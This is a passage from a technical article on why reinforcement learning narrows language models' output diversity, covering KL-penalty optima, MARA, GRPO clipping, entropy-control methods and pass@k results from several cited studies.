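They tested the method on HypoSpace, a benchmark of problems with several valid answers, using the language model Gemma-3 4B. The comparison included FlowRL, another method designed to match the distribution of rewards. Each figure gives the share of all valid answers found, averaged over five runs:

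| Task | GRPO | FlowRL | GRPO with inverse-probability scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal graphs | 16.0% | 12.8% | 43.9% |
| 3D structures | 31.6% | 26.9% | 90.0% |
| Boolean expressions | 9.5% | 10.7% | 60.7% |

In a search for drug-like molecules, the scaled method found 7,371 distinct molecules with rewards above 0.80 in 10,000 evaluations, while the established method REINVENT found 5,695. Above 0.85, the scaled method found 1,580 and REINVENT found 418. These are averages over three runs.

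In a small grid experiment, two outcomes earned the same reward, but 35 paths led to one and seven to the other. GRPO found both early, then settled on the one with more paths despite an entropy bonus. With scaling, the policy kept both outcomes but still used only a few of the paths to each. Collapse is not inevitable in general, because a bonus changes the objective. With a bonus over outcomes, the exact optimum gives equally rewarded outcomes equal probabilities.

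The scaling depends on the estimated probabilities, which are crude in small groups and noisy when there are many possible outcomes. Sinha and colleagues limit the correction by raising any estimate below a threshold to that threshold. On the causal task, results across 15 settings of group size and threshold ranged from 17.6% to 43.9%, without a steady trend, and the main comparison used the best result. The method also needs a rule for deciding when two answers count as the same outcome, and it does not apply directly to algorithms that learn from a separate value estimate.

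Scaling cannot recover an outcome that never appears in a group, so it would not have shortened the delay after the swap in the two-solution example. If it had been used from the start, though, it would have kept the two solutions at about 56% and 44%, and the learner would have responded to the corrected scores immediately. This depends on the faulty score giving the second solution some credit. If that score had been zero instead of 0.8, the second solution's share would also have gone to zero.

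## What a KL penalty asks for: the "1 or 2" task

Developers of language models use a KL penalty towards the starting model more often than an entropy bonus. They add the penalty to keep the text coherent while the model learns to earn more reward. Whether it also preserves the starting model's variety depends on which policy scores best under the penalised reward, and on whether training reaches that policy.

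### The policy that perfect optimisation would produce

With a KL penalty of strength β, the learner maximises

J(π) = Σ π(y) R(y) − β D(π‖π_ref),

where the sum runs over all possible answers y, R(y) is the reward and π_ref is the reference policy. Writing out the KL divergence and collecting terms gives

J(π) = −β Σ π(y) ln [π(y) / (π_ref(y) e^(R(y)/β))].

The denominators do not sum to one, but dividing them by their total Z turns them into a probability distribution,

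G(y) = π_ref(y) e^(R(y)/β) / Z,

and the objective becomes

J(π) = β ln Z − β D(π‖G).

The first term is the same for every policy, and the divergence in the second is zero only when π equals G. The policy that maximises the penalised reward is therefore G, the reference probability times e^(R/β), normalised.

Hedge multiplies each probability by e^R at every step, so it would get from the reference policy to G in 1/β steps. A penalty of 0.01 allows as much narrowing as 100 steps of Hedge, and a penalty of 0.001 allows as much as 1,000 steps.

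GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, use the ratio of two answers' probabilities to work out when the optimum is varied. Z cancels, which leaves

ln [G(y₁)/G(y₂)] = ln [π_ref(y₁)/π_ref(y₂)] + [R(y₁) − R(y₂)]/β.

If the reference policy gives both answers the same probability, only the difference in their rewards makes one more likely than the other. GX-Chen and colleagues describe β = 0.001 as a common setting. With that β and a reward gap of 0.1, the higher-reward answer becomes e^100 (about 2.7 × 10^43) times as likely as the other.

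If the rewards are equal, the last term vanishes and the ratio stays as it was in the reference policy. A correct answer that starts out eight times as common as another correct answer is still eight times as common at the optimum. This holds for every β, so weakening the penalty doesn't reduce the ratio. Adding an entropy bonus of strength η does reduce it, because the bonus raises the reference probabilities to the power β/(β + η). If η = β, a ratio of 8 to 1 shrinks to about 2.8 to 1.

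When both the rewards and the reference probabilities differ, β determines which answer is more likely. GX-Chen and colleagues give an example with two peaks. One has a reward of 0.75 and a log reference probability of about −4.05, and the other has a reward of 1.0 and a log reference probability of about −5.95. The peaks are equally likely at β = 0.25/1.90, or about 0.132. At β = 0.15 the lower-scoring peak is 1.3 times as likely as the other, and at 0.10 the higher-scoring one is 1.8 times as likely. At 0.01 it is about 11 billion times as likely. The more likely peak in their trained policies also changed between 0.15 and 0.10. A stronger penalty would keep both peaks but also leave more probability on answers with low rewards.

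### Forward and reverse KL

Because KL divergence is not symmetric, a designer can penalise either D(π‖π_ref), the reverse KL used above, or D(π_ref‖π), the forward KL. According to a common rule of thumb, a distribution fitted by reverse KL settles on one peak of the target, while one fitted by forward KL covers them all. GX-Chen and colleagues show that this holds when the fitted distribution is a single bell curve, but a distribution flexible enough to match the target reproduces all its peaks under either divergence.

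With a forward KL penalty, the optimum is

G_fwd(y) = β π_ref(y) / [Λ − R(y)],

where Λ is a number above the highest reward, chosen so that the probabilities sum to one. Answers with equal rewards again keep their reference ratio. GX-Chen and colleagues conclude that variety depends mainly on β, the rewards and the reference probabilities, and less on the direction of the penalty.

The direction matters a great deal, however, if the reward is later corrected. In the two-solution example, with scores of 1.0 and 0.8 and a reference policy that gives each solution one half, the two penalties lead to very different waits for a learner that draws eight samples a step:

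| β | Probability of the second solution, reverse KL | Average wait to see it after the swap | Probability of the second solution, forward KL | Average wait to see it after the swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.119 | 1.6 steps | 0.191 | 1.2 steps |
| 0.01 | 0.000000002 | about 61 million steps | 0.024 | 5.6 steps |
| 0.001 | about 10^−87 | about 10^86 steps | 0.0025 | 51 steps |

As β shrinks, the lower-scoring solution's probability falls exponentially in 1/β under reverse KL, but only in proportion to β under forward KL. A share of 0.25% is too small to count as variety in GX-Chen and colleagues' sense, but large enough for a learner to detect that the scores have changed.

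These formulas describe a training run only if its code optimises the intended objective. *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) examines two common ways of estimating the reverse KL from sampled text. If r is a token's probability under the reference policy divided by its probability under the current one, the first estimate is −ln r and the second is r − 1 − ln r. Both estimates are correct on average, but their gradients may not be. When each policy update uses fresh samples, only the first estimate gives the right gradient, and only if the code subtracts it from the reward. If the code puts the first estimate in the loss function instead, the estimate's average gradient is zero, so on average the penalty has no effect at any β.

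GRPO puts the second estimate in the loss. GX-Chen and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that this may accidentally estimate the forward KL. In Shah and colleagues' experiments with Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on mathematics problems, this version trained stably despite its biased gradient. Training broke down when they subtracted the second estimate from the reward instead. The version with an unbiased gradient produced better models, on mathematics and on science questions outside the training task.

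### Nearly every run settled on one answer

GX-Chen and colleagues asked the language model Qwen2.5-3B to generate an integer, either 1 or 2, uniformly at random. The model earned a reward of 1 for printing either number in the required format and 0 for anything else. They trained it for about 500 steps with several random seeds and values of β. Most runs learned the format and reached a reward close to 1. With an ordinary KL penalty, all but one of the runs plotted ended up giving only one of the two answers, in most cases 1, which the original model already gave more often.

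The reward does not penalize this, since a model that always prints 1 gets full marks. The KL penalty does, and the optimum it defines includes both numbers. If the original model printed four 1s for every 2, one valid answer in five would still be a 2 at the optimum, whatever the value of β. GX-Chen and colleagues' preprint does not report the original ratio, so it may have been very uneven. But a ratio favoring 1 cannot explain the runs that settled on 2, because 1 would be the more common answer at the optimum in every run.

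Something in the training process must therefore have pushed the policy away from the optimum. One possible cause is an effect described by Sinha and colleagues, in which the more common of two equally good outcomes grows faster. This effect applies here while some answers are still invalid. It could explain an early lead, but their proof that one outcome takes over leaves out the KL penalty, so it does not show that the lead must last. Sampling can also favour one number by chance, as in genetic drift, which would explain why a few runs ended on 2.

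The penalty does pull the policy back toward the reference policy, but weakly. Suppose a simple softmax policy has only two valid answers. The reference policy gives them in a ratio of 5 to 3, but training has reduced the rarer one to 3%. With exact gradients, a learning rate of 1 and β = 0.001, the policy would need more than 10,000 steps to bring the rarer answer back to 30%. These steps are not directly comparable with a language model's, but the calculation shows that a policy can stay far from its optimum for a long time.

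The abstract of the 2026 conference version of *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* attributes diversity collapse to the objective, whatever algorithm optimises it. The log-ratio formula supports this when rewards differ and β is small. When rewards are equal, the formula shows only that an existing imbalance persists, so the objective alone does not explain the "1 or 2" result.

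### A weak preference among valid answers

A reward of 1 for valid answers and 0 for invalid ones is an extreme case of equal rewards. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, points out that without a KL penalty, every distribution over valid answers has an average reward of 1. A policy that always repeats one correct answer therefore does as well as one that gives a thousand different correct answers.

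The KL penalty breaks this tie in favour of the filtered model, which is the reference policy restricted to valid answers and rescaled. As β approaches zero, G approaches the filtered model, but the tie-break is weak. Suppose the reference policy is right 10% of the time and spreads that 10% evenly over 100 valid answers. The filtered model's KL divergence from the reference is then −ln 0.1, or 2.3 nats, while that of a policy that always gives the same valid answer is −ln 0.001, or 6.9 nats. At β = 0.001, the difference amounts to only 0.0046 points of reward, so the single-answer policy would score higher than a fully varied one that is wrong 0.5% of the time.

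Such a small β is hard to justify by accuracy at the optimum. With the same reference policy, G is valid 90% of the time at a β of 0.23 and 99.96% of the time at 0.1. Dymetman suggests choosing the share of valid answers first and calculating β from it, because the same β leads to different accuracy with different reference policies.

He argues that small values of β are harmful when the policy class, the set of distributions the model can represent, does not include the filtered model. He calls this misspecification, which here refers to the policy class and not the reward. His verifier is correct throughout. A language model can easily learn to repeat one valid text, but to reproduce the filtered model it may have to coordinate choices that are far apart in the text, which some models provably cannot do.

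His example uses sequences of three tokens, each 0, 1 or 2. A sequence is valid if its first and last tokens match, as they do in 9 of the 27 sequences. The reference policy produces a valid sequence about 35% of the time. The trained policy chooses its last token based only on the middle one, without access to the first. At β = 0.2, it put 97% of its probability on 000, 111 and 222. At β = 0.1, it put 97% on 000 alone, and at β = 0.01, 99.6%. The filtered model gives about half of its probability to the six valid sequences that these policies almost never produced. The overall pattern was the same when the experiment was repeated with eight random reference policies.

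The policy class explains only part of this narrowing. A policy of this kind that always produces valid sequences can pair each middle token with only one outer token, so it can use at most three of the nine valid sequences. The further collapse onto one sequence is a failure of the optimisation, because a policy that divided its probability among 000, 111 and 222 in proportion to their reference probabilities would be just as valid as one that always produced 000, and closer to the reference policy.

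Dymetman found a similar failure in a policy class that did contain the filtered model. At small β, the strong early push towards valid sequences made the policy converge on a single valid sequence before it got near the optimum. Starting from a policy trained at a moderate β greatly reduced the problem.

### Changing the rewards of good answers

GX-Chen and colleagues propose a method called Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA), which changes the rewards so that the optimum gives all good answers the same probability. For each batch of answers, it works as follows:

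1. It counts an answer as good if its reward is at least τ, a threshold that the user sets.
2. It picks an anchor z, the good answer with the highest reference probability.
3. It replaces the reward of each good answer y with R(z) + β ln [π_ref(z)/π_ref(y)]. All other rewards stay the same.

The added term cancels the advantage that common answers have in the reference policy. If the reference policy made 1 four times as likely as 2, then at β = 0.01 an answer of 1 would earn 1 point and an answer of 2 would earn 1.014. In the "1 or 2" task, many MARA runs printed the two numbers about equally often and still learned the format. The method needs no separate measure of how much answers differ.

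MARA requires giving up any preference among good answers. In the example with two peaks, a threshold of 0.7 would count both as good, and the lower-scoring peak would be the anchor. At β = 0.1, the reward of the better peak would fall from 1.0 to 0.94. MARA also relies on the reward to identify good answers, so if the reward overrates a rare bad answer, MARA makes that answer more common.

GX-Chen and colleagues tested MARA on open-ended chat with Qwen3-1.7B. One reward model supplied the training reward, and a different one scored the answers to test prompts. They compared it with GRPO and with RLOO, which compares each answer with the average of the others in its group. Higher is better in every column:

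| Method | Training reward | Test reward | Variety of word sequences | Difference in meaning | Distinct kinds of answer among ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 10.94 | 1.17 | 0.413 | 0.220 | 4.01 |
| GRPO | 14.80 | 1.32 | 0.497 | 0.193 | 3.96 |
| RLOO | 15.56 | 1.28 | 0.514 | 0.192 | 3.88 |
| MARA, reverse KL | 15.42 | 1.45 | 0.543 | 0.186 | 4.14 |
| MARA, forward KL | 15.33 | 1.60 | 0.568 | 0.193 | 4.62 |

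MARA had the best test rewards, the most varied wording and the most distinct kinds of answer, though RLOO earned a higher training reward. The original model's answers differed most in meaning, and those of MARA with reverse KL differed least. MARA with reverse KL led RLOO by 0.26 in distinct kinds of answer, which is about the standard error of either figure. MARA with forward KL had a more convincing lead of 0.74.

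The result may be mixed partly because MARA gives equal probability to texts rather than to ideas. If one good idea can be worded in nine ways and another in only one, the first idea gets 90% of the total probability.

In the molecule experiments, GX-Chen and colleagues added MARA to REINVENT and allowed 10,000 reward evaluations per run. The score combined predicted binding to a protein, drug-likeness and whether a program could find a way to synthesise the molecule. In the easier of two tasks, REINVENT with MARA found an average, over five runs, of 6,834 distinct molecules scoring above 0.80 and 1,796 above 0.85, compared with 6,569 and 1,614 for REINVENT alone. In the harder task, which allowed only one type of chemical reaction, REINVENT with MARA averaged 5,635 above 0.80 and 1,235 above 0.85, compared with 5,433 and 1,098 for REINVENT alone.

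The higher yield with MARA did not bring more variety. In the easier task, the number of structurally separate groups above 0.80 fell from 67 to 59. The gains in yield also depended on a setting called sigma. MARA found more molecules at 128, the value used in the main comparison, and at 512. At 256, REINVENT alone did better in three of four comparisons. In the harder task, it averaged 1,488 molecules above 0.85 at that setting, more than MARA averaged at any of the three.

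### Training towards the filtered model directly

Another approach keeps the reward and replaces the objective with a divergence from the filtered model. Reverse KL can't be used here because the filtered model gives invalid answers zero probability. That makes the divergence infinite for any policy that ever produces one, as every policy with a softmax output does. The forward KL from the filtered model to the policy is finite, and minimising it amounts to ordinary training on valid answers drawn from the reference policy. This can take many samples. If the reference policy is right once in 1,000 attempts, each training example takes 1,000 draws on average.

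*Whatever remains must be true* (Kruszewski et al., 2026) uses α-divergences, which range from forward KL as α approaches 0 to reverse KL as α approaches 1. Dymetman, a co-author, says that lower α gave more variety and that changing α traded precision against coverage. He also cites *The Choice of Divergence* (2025), which identifies reverse KL as a main cause of diversity collapse and reports that forward KL and a related divergence improved accuracy both with one attempt and with several.

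These results seem to conflict with GX-Chen and colleagues' view that the direction of the KL matters little. They differ partly because GX-Chen and colleagues analyse a reward with a forward KL penalty added, and the gradient of that combined objective is not that of a forward KL towards any fixed target. They also assume that the policy can represent the optimum. When it can't, the old rule of thumb applies again, and forward KL spreads the policy over the whole target but produces some invalid answers.

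In Dymetman's example, the best policy by forward KL was valid only 39% of the time, barely more often than the reference policy. It stayed much closer to the filtered model than the policies trained with a small β, but it would be a poor choice for anyone who wanted valid sequences. Targeting the filtered model also doesn't help answers that are rare in the reference policy, because it preserves the ratios between valid answers, whereas MARA changes them.

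### A probability above zero

In *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models*, Juneja, Nathani and Wang (2025) claim that KL and entropy terms prevent diversity collapse. They train a generator to write subtly wrong steps in mathematical solutions and a second model to detect them. With a KL penalty, the generator's optimum has the same form as G. If the reference policy gives every option a probability above zero, so does G, because e^(R/β) is always positive. They conclude that the generator cannot collapse to a deterministic policy or to one with only a few options.

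The proof correctly shows that no probability reaches zero, but that doesn't guarantee useful variety. With equal reference probabilities, a reward gap of 0.1 and β = 0.001, the worse of two answers has a probability of about 4 × 10^−44, which is far too small for any learner to draw it. A softmax policy gives every option a positive probability even without a penalty, and every option can have a positive probability while one dominates, as 000 does at 99.6% in Dymetman's example. Juneja and colleagues themselves note that the policy concentrates near the highest-scoring options as the penalty weakens.

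The formula for G provides a stronger guarantee for some answers. Z can't be larger than e^(R_max/β), where R_max is the highest reward, so every answer with the highest reward has at least its reference probability at the optimum. An answer that scores Δ below the highest reward is guaranteed only e^(−Δ/β) times its reference probability. The penalty therefore protects the answers that the reward ranks first, but gives little protection to a good answer that the reward underrates. These guarantees apply only at the optimum, which most runs in the "1 or 2" task did not reach.

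Besides using the penalty, Juneja and colleagues fill half of the detector's training data with wrong steps from current and earlier versions of the generator. Like a hall of fame in coevolution, this keeps old errors in the data even if the current generator has almost stopped producing them.

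## Language models trained on checkable maths answers

A maths question usually has one correct final answer and many lines of reasoning that lead to it. A program can compare a model's final answer with a stored solution and award 1 point for a match and 0 otherwise. This is called a verifiable reward, and it leaves less room for error than a hand-written score or a human judgement. Policies trained on it still narrow early, as policies did in the "1 or 2" task, and researchers disagree about whether the narrowing causes them to stop improving.

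### Group-based training

The most common method is GRPO, which compares each answer with other answers to the same question:

1. For each question, the policy writes a group of answers, often eight.
2. A program scores each answer 1 or 0.
3. The algorithm subtracts the group's average score from each answer's score and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result is the answer's advantage.
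4. Every token of an answer receives that answer's advantage. The update makes these tokens more likely if the advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative.

If one of the eight answers in a group is correct, its advantage is 2.65 and each wrong answer gets −0.38. If seven are correct, each of them gets 0.38 and the wrong one gets −2.65. If all eight score the same, every advantage is zero and the question has no effect on the policy. When the policy solves a question 1% of the time, only 7.7% of groups contain a correct answer, so GRPO learns from that question about once in 13 visits.

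Writing answers is slow, so developers often make several updates from one batch. After the first update, the policy in training no longer matches the one that wrote the answers. GRPO therefore weights each token by the ratio w of its new probability to its old one, and it maximises

min{wA, clip(w, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)A},

where A is the advantage and clip holds w between the two limits. With the usual ε of 0.2, a token with a positive advantage stops receiving a push once its probability has risen by 20%, and a token with a negative advantage stops once its probability has fallen by 20%. Jia and colleagues point out that clipping only removes the incentive to go further and does not enforce a hard bound.

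The upper limit mainly holds back rare tokens. A token with a probability of 90% can never reach the limit, because a relative increase of 20% would take it above 100%. A token at 1% can rise only to 1.2% in one batch, and at that pace it needs 22 batches to reach 50%.

Some versions of GRPO leave out the KL penalty, because earlier work found that it limits how much the policy can learn.

### Why entropy falls as the score rises

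Policy entropy usually drops soon after training begins. In *Understanding and Preventing Entropy Collapse in RLVR with On-Policy Entropy Flow Optimization*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO. The model's entropy started at about 0.25 per token, fell sharply within 50 steps and soon came close to zero.

Cui and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, fitted a curve to this pattern in runs without entropy control:

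R = −a e^H + b,

where R is the test score, H is the policy entropy, and a and b are fitted constants. According to this equation, the policy buys its score with entropy. When H reaches zero there is none left to spend, and the score can't rise above b − a. With invented values of a = 0.2 and b = 0.6, reducing the entropy from 1 to 0.5 raises the score from 0.06 to 0.27, and reducing it from 0.5 to zero raises the score only to 0.40.

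The same group explained the fall in entropy by a covariance between how probable a token already is and how large its advantage is. Petrenko, Lipkin and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning*, derive a similar result. Under a simplifying assumption about how tokens share parameters, one small update changes the entropy at a given point in the text in proportion to

−Σ π(a)² A(a) [ln π(a) + H],

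where the sum runs over the possible next tokens. The bracket is positive for tokens that are more probable than average, on a logarithmic scale, and negative for the others.

Suppose the policy gives one token a probability of 0.9 and another 0.1, and only the first leads to a correct answer. The expression is −0.036, so entropy falls. If only the rare token leads to a correct answer, the expression is +0.036 and entropy rises. A good base model already gives higher probability to tokens that lead to correct answers, so the first case is more common. Petrenko and colleagues conclude that entropy tends to fall even if the policy never trains on outdated answers.

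The evidence conflicts on how much outdated answers add to the fall in entropy. Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, report an entropy of 0.118 with one update per batch, 0.023 with two and 0.018 with four. Petrenko and colleagues found that GRPO, which reused its answers, lost nearly 90% of its entropy, while a method that used each batch once lost considerably less. In Xu and colleagues' runs, however, entropy collapsed about as fast with one update per batch as with eight. This may be partly because they used a higher learning rate for the single update.

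### Remedies and their measured effects

The simplest remedy is to raise the upper clipping limit. DAPO, a method from Yu and colleagues (2025), raises it from 1.2 to 1.28 and leaves the lower limit at 0.8. The probability of a rare token in a correct answer can then rise more with each batch. Xu and colleagues found that the upper limit tended to block updates that would have raised entropy, and the lower limit tended to block updates that would have reduced it. Consistent with this, Jin and colleagues found that relaxing the lower limit to 0.72 made the collapse worse and tightening it to 0.88 made it milder.

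A rounding error can cancel the effect of the higher limit. Petrenko and colleagues found that common training software rounds the logarithms of the probabilities to 16 bits before it computes the ratio w. The errors average out in the logarithms, but taking the exponential turns them into an upward bias in w, so tokens reach the upper limit too early and the lower limit too late. With the rounding fixed and a more precise number format, DAPO's entropy on one task rose during training instead of collapsing. Software faults may therefore have caused some of the collapses reported in the literature.

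Cui and colleagues propose two remedies, which act on the tokens that contribute most to the covariance. Clip-Cov leaves some of these tokens out of the update, and KL-Cov applies a KL penalty to these tokens.

Jin and colleagues control entropy by adjusting the weight of tokens with positive advantages. A positive advantage makes the sampled token more likely, and that token was usually common already. A negative advantage usually takes probability away from a common token and spreads it over the rest. When they trained on only one kind of token, entropy ended at 0.015 with positive advantages alone and at 0.884 with negative advantages alone. Their method multiplies the loss on positive-advantage tokens by a weight between 0 and 1. The weight starts at 0, rises by 0.05 when entropy is at or above a target of 0.2, and falls by 0.05 when entropy is below it.

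Petrenko and colleagues propose two methods that steer entropy back towards its starting level. ADAPO moves the upper clipping limit between 1.2 and 1.32, by changing ε by 5% at a time. REPO changes the advantage itself to

A(a) − β [ln π(a) + H].

In the tested version, β is proportional to the size of the advantage. If β is 0.05 and the two tokens again have probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, an advantage of 1 becomes 0.99 for the common token and 1.10 for the rare one. An advantage of −1 becomes −1.01 for the common token and −0.90 for the rare one. Rare tokens are therefore rewarded more for correct answers and penalised less for wrong ones. A controller doubles the strength of the correction when entropy is below its starting level and halves it when entropy is above that level.

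Xu and colleagues' method, OPEFO, estimates how much each token's update will change entropy. It multiplies the updates that raise entropy by 1 + λ and those that lower it by 1 − λ, choosing λ so that the total estimated increase and decrease cancel. If the estimated decreases add up to 3 and the increases to 1, λ is 0.5 and both totals become 1.5.

Jin et al. and Xu et al. both trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the same collection of about 17,000 questions, so their results can be compared. The first three columns of figures show Jin et al.'s results on five maths benchmarks. Pass@64 is the share of questions for which at least one of 64 sampled answers is correct. The last column shows Xu et al.'s results on six benchmarks.

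| Method | Entropy | Average accuracy | Pass@64 | Average accuracy, Xu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | not given | 20.4% | 68.4% | 21.2% |
| GRPO, several updates per batch | 0.018 | 45.0% | 71.3% | 45.5% |
| GRPO, one update per batch | 0.118 | 44.1% | 74.4% | 50.1% |
| Higher upper limit | 0.539 | 44.0% | 73.8% | 49.8% |
| Clip-Cov | 0.209 | 45.0% | 75.8% | 50.7% |
| KL-Cov | 0.197 | 43.5% | 74.4% | 50.5% |
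| Reweighted positive advantages | 0.187 | 45.7% | 73.2% | not tested |
| OPEFO | not tested | not tested | not tested | 52.4% |

Among the trained models in the table, Jin and colleagues' entropy values differ by a factor of 30, while average accuracy stays within about two points. Pass@64 varies more, and every listed method that kept more entropy than GRPO with several updates also had a higher Pass@64. The tighter lower limit of 0.88, which is not in the table, is an exception because it kept more entropy (0.047) but had a Pass@64 of only 69.4%. These figures are imprecise because two of the five benchmarks have only 30 questions each, so one more solved question in either adds 0.7 points to the average.

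Xu and colleagues report larger gains in accuracy, but most of the gain comes from GRPO with a single update per batch. They also chose each method's checkpoint by its average score on the test benchmarks, which inflates every method's reported score. The average λ in OPEFO was only about 0.001, so it is hard to see how the reweighting could produce a further 2.3 points.

The covariance may matter less than the number of positive updates removed. When Jin and colleagues deleted the gradients of a small random subset of positive-advantage tokens, average accuracy was 44.9%, almost the same as with Clip-Cov, though Pass@64 was lower, at 73.1%. In Jia and colleagues' comparison on Qwen3-8B, DAPO averaged 61.9%, KL-Cov 61.1% and Clip-Cov 58.0%. On a smaller Llama model, KL-Cov scored slightly higher than DAPO, and Clip-Cov scored slightly lower than DAPO.

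### Whether low entropy causes the plateau

Cui and colleagues' equation suggests that the score stops rising because the policy runs out of entropy. If so, a policy that keeps its entropy should be able to go on improving.

Evidence against this comes from Jia and colleagues, who gave Qwen3-8B temporary entropy bonuses that raised entropy but not the final plateau. They added 0.01 times the entropy to the objective in one run and to the reward in the other. When the bonuses ended, both runs at first lagged behind a run that never had one.

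Jia and colleagues also object that the familiar pattern, in which accuracy levels off as entropy drops, appears in curves averaged over about a dozen runs, while individual methods follow quite different paths. Jin and colleagues found no general relation either. Over the course of training, the rank correlation between entropy and average accuracy ranged from −0.89 on a coding benchmark to +0.63 on instruction following, and was weak on most of the maths benchmarks.

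Jia and colleagues instead blame the force with which the reward pushes the policy towards higher-scoring answers. Their sharpness factor comes from the KL-regularised optimum of the previous case:

κ = (r⁺ − r⁻)/β,

where r⁺ and r⁻ are the rewards of a better and a worse answer and β is the strength of the KL penalty. At the optimum, the odds in favour of the better answer are e^κ times what they were in the reference policy.

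They trained Qwen3-8B with three values of κ, using a version of GRPO that does not divide by the standard deviation:

| Reward gap | β | κ | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.001 | 5,000 | earliest plateau |
| 2 | 0.001 | 2,000 | later plateau |
| 1 | 0.005 | 200 | latest plateau, lower final accuracy |

Lower sharpness delayed convergence but did not improve the result. The optimum can hardly explain the differences between the runs. Even at κ = 200, the odds of a correct answer are multiplied by about 10^87 at the optimum, so the optimal policy practically never gives a wrong answer in any of the three settings. The runs must have differed in how fast and by what route they approached that policy. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that κ describes the target and not the speed, which they measure separately as the change in log odds after a single update. The three runs also changed the reward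 gap and the KL penalty together, so the experiment doesn't separate their effects.

Their remedy, reward budgeting, reduces the pressure only on questions that the policy already answers well. Each question has a fixed budget of one point, which the correct answers in a group share equally. The algorithm then subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward, without dividing by the standard deviation.

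| Correct answers out of eight | GRPO advantage, correct and wrong | Reward budgeting, correct and wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.65 and −0.38 | 0.88 and −0.13 |
| 4 | 1.00 and −1.00 | 0.13 and −0.13 |
| 7 | 0.38 and −2.65 | 0.02 and −0.13 |

GRPO separates correct from wrong answers equally strongly whether one or seven of the eight answers are correct. With reward budgeting, the gap between correct and wrong answers shrinks from 1 when one is correct to 0.14 when seven are.

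Jia and colleagues prove that, without clipping, the average update with groups of size G follows the gradient of

Σ [1 − (1 − p)^m]/m, for m from 1 to G − 1,

where p is the chance of a correct answer. Each bracket is the probability that at least one of m attempts succeeds. For groups of eight, the method therefore maximises a weighted sum of pass@1 to pass@7, with the most weight on pass@1. A small increase in p counts 4.7 times as much on a question that the policy solves 10% of the time as on one that it solves 90% of the time. Under the ordinary average reward, both would count the same.

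Adding reward budgeting to GRPO raised Qwen3-8B's average over five benchmarks from 59.9% to 66.5%, including gains of 10 points on each of two sets of AIME competition problems. With five other training methods, the average gain was between 3.2 and 4.9 points. On Llama3.2-3B-Instruct, average pass@8 rose by 2.9 to 5.8 points, and the largest gain was 12.5 points on a set of 40 problems. Removing the KL penalty made little difference. Entropy was mostly lower with reward budgeting, so the gains did not come from keeping entropy high.

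This evidence comes from the designers of the method, who trained each main configuration once. Ten points on an AIME set equal three of its 30 problems. All the AIME scores reported for Qwen3-8B correspond to a whole number of problems, which would be very unlikely if they were averages over eight answers per problem, so they may not measure exactly what the paper describes. The consistency of the results across six training methods and two models still strengthens the evidence.

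Supporters of entropy control can answer that a temporary bonus is a poor test. Petrenko and colleagues argue that entropy matters throughout training, and in their experiments test accuracy rose with a policy's cumulative entropy up to a given checkpoint. However, this is a correlation between runs that also differed in other ways. Jin and colleagues ran a more direct test, using an adjustable bonus to hold entropy near its original level throughout training. Accuracy on the 2024 AIME problems reached 34.0%, compared with 31.4% for GRPO. This supports entropy control, but it equally contradicts the idea that a policy must give up entropy to score higher. The average gain across all five benchmarks was only 0.4 points.

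Average accuracy can also hide what a model loses when its policy narrows. Jin and colleagues found that training with GRPO made the model more confident in both correct and wrong answers and reduced the gap in probability between them. Overconfidence was worse when the collapse was stronger.

The best argument for preserving entropy is that it can help a model keep learning when the task changes. Petrenko and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on competition maths and then on AppWorld, a benchmark in which a model completes tasks by operating simulated apps. They also trained it in the reverse order. In both directions, policies first trained with GRPO learned poorly in the second stage, while those first trained with DAPO, and especially REPO, started that stage with more entropy and kept improving. The results are averages of three runs. Switching tasks is a drastic form of reward drift, and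 the result matches the two-solution example, where keeping some probability on both solutions helped only after the scores changed.

Even in Petrenko and colleagues' study, entropy control was not essential for training on a single task. Their best AppWorld result, 79% on the normal test set and 71% on the harder one, came from a larger model trained without it. That run used fresh answers for every update and the more precise number format.

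Jia and colleagues claim that raising entropy is not enough to lift the plateau, not that entropy never matters. The results fit that claim. They also suggest that a method can improve the final score by reinforcing less strongly what the policy already does well, whether entropy goes up or down.

### One attempt or many

In 2025, Yue and colleagues argued that training on checkable answers mostly makes a model better at producing answers it could already find. Trained models do better than their base models with one attempt per question, but the base models overtake them when given many attempts. On this view, the training narrows the range of questions a model can solve while making it more reliable within that range.

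Training can raise average pass@1 while lowering average pass@64. Suppose a base model solves each of two questions 10% of the time, and training raises the success rate on the first to 90% but reduces it to zero on the second. Average pass@1 rises from 10% to 45%, while average pass@64 falls from 99.9% to 50%.

GRPO does little to protect questions that the model rarely solves. A question with a 1% success rate has a 47% chance of being solved in 64 attempts, so it contributes a good deal to pass@64. But GRPO learns from it only about once in 13 visits, and the rest of the time nothing counteracts the changes caused by training on other questions. Petrenko and colleagues mention studies that improved accuracy by rewarding agreement with the model's own majority answer, or even by giving rewards at random. They attribute these results to the policy concentrating on what the base model already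 considered likely, which helps pass@1 but harms pass@k.

In *ProRL*, by contrast, Liu and colleagues (2025) argue that training for long enough does extend what a model can solve. Chen and colleagues (2025) accept that pass@k is worth protecting and train on it directly.

Jin and colleagues' results include the base model, so they bear on the question. With one update per batch, GRPO beat the base model in Pass@64 on all five maths benchmarks. With four updates, it did better on both AIME sets and worse on the other three:

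| Benchmark | Base model | GRPO, one update | GRPO, four updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 60.0% | 63.3% | 63.3% |
| AIME 2025 | 33.3% | 50.0% | 56.7% |
| MATH500 | 95.6% | 96.8% | 90.8% |
| AMC 2023 | 92.5% | 97.5% | 90.0% |
| Minerva Math | 60.3% | 64.3% | 55.5% |

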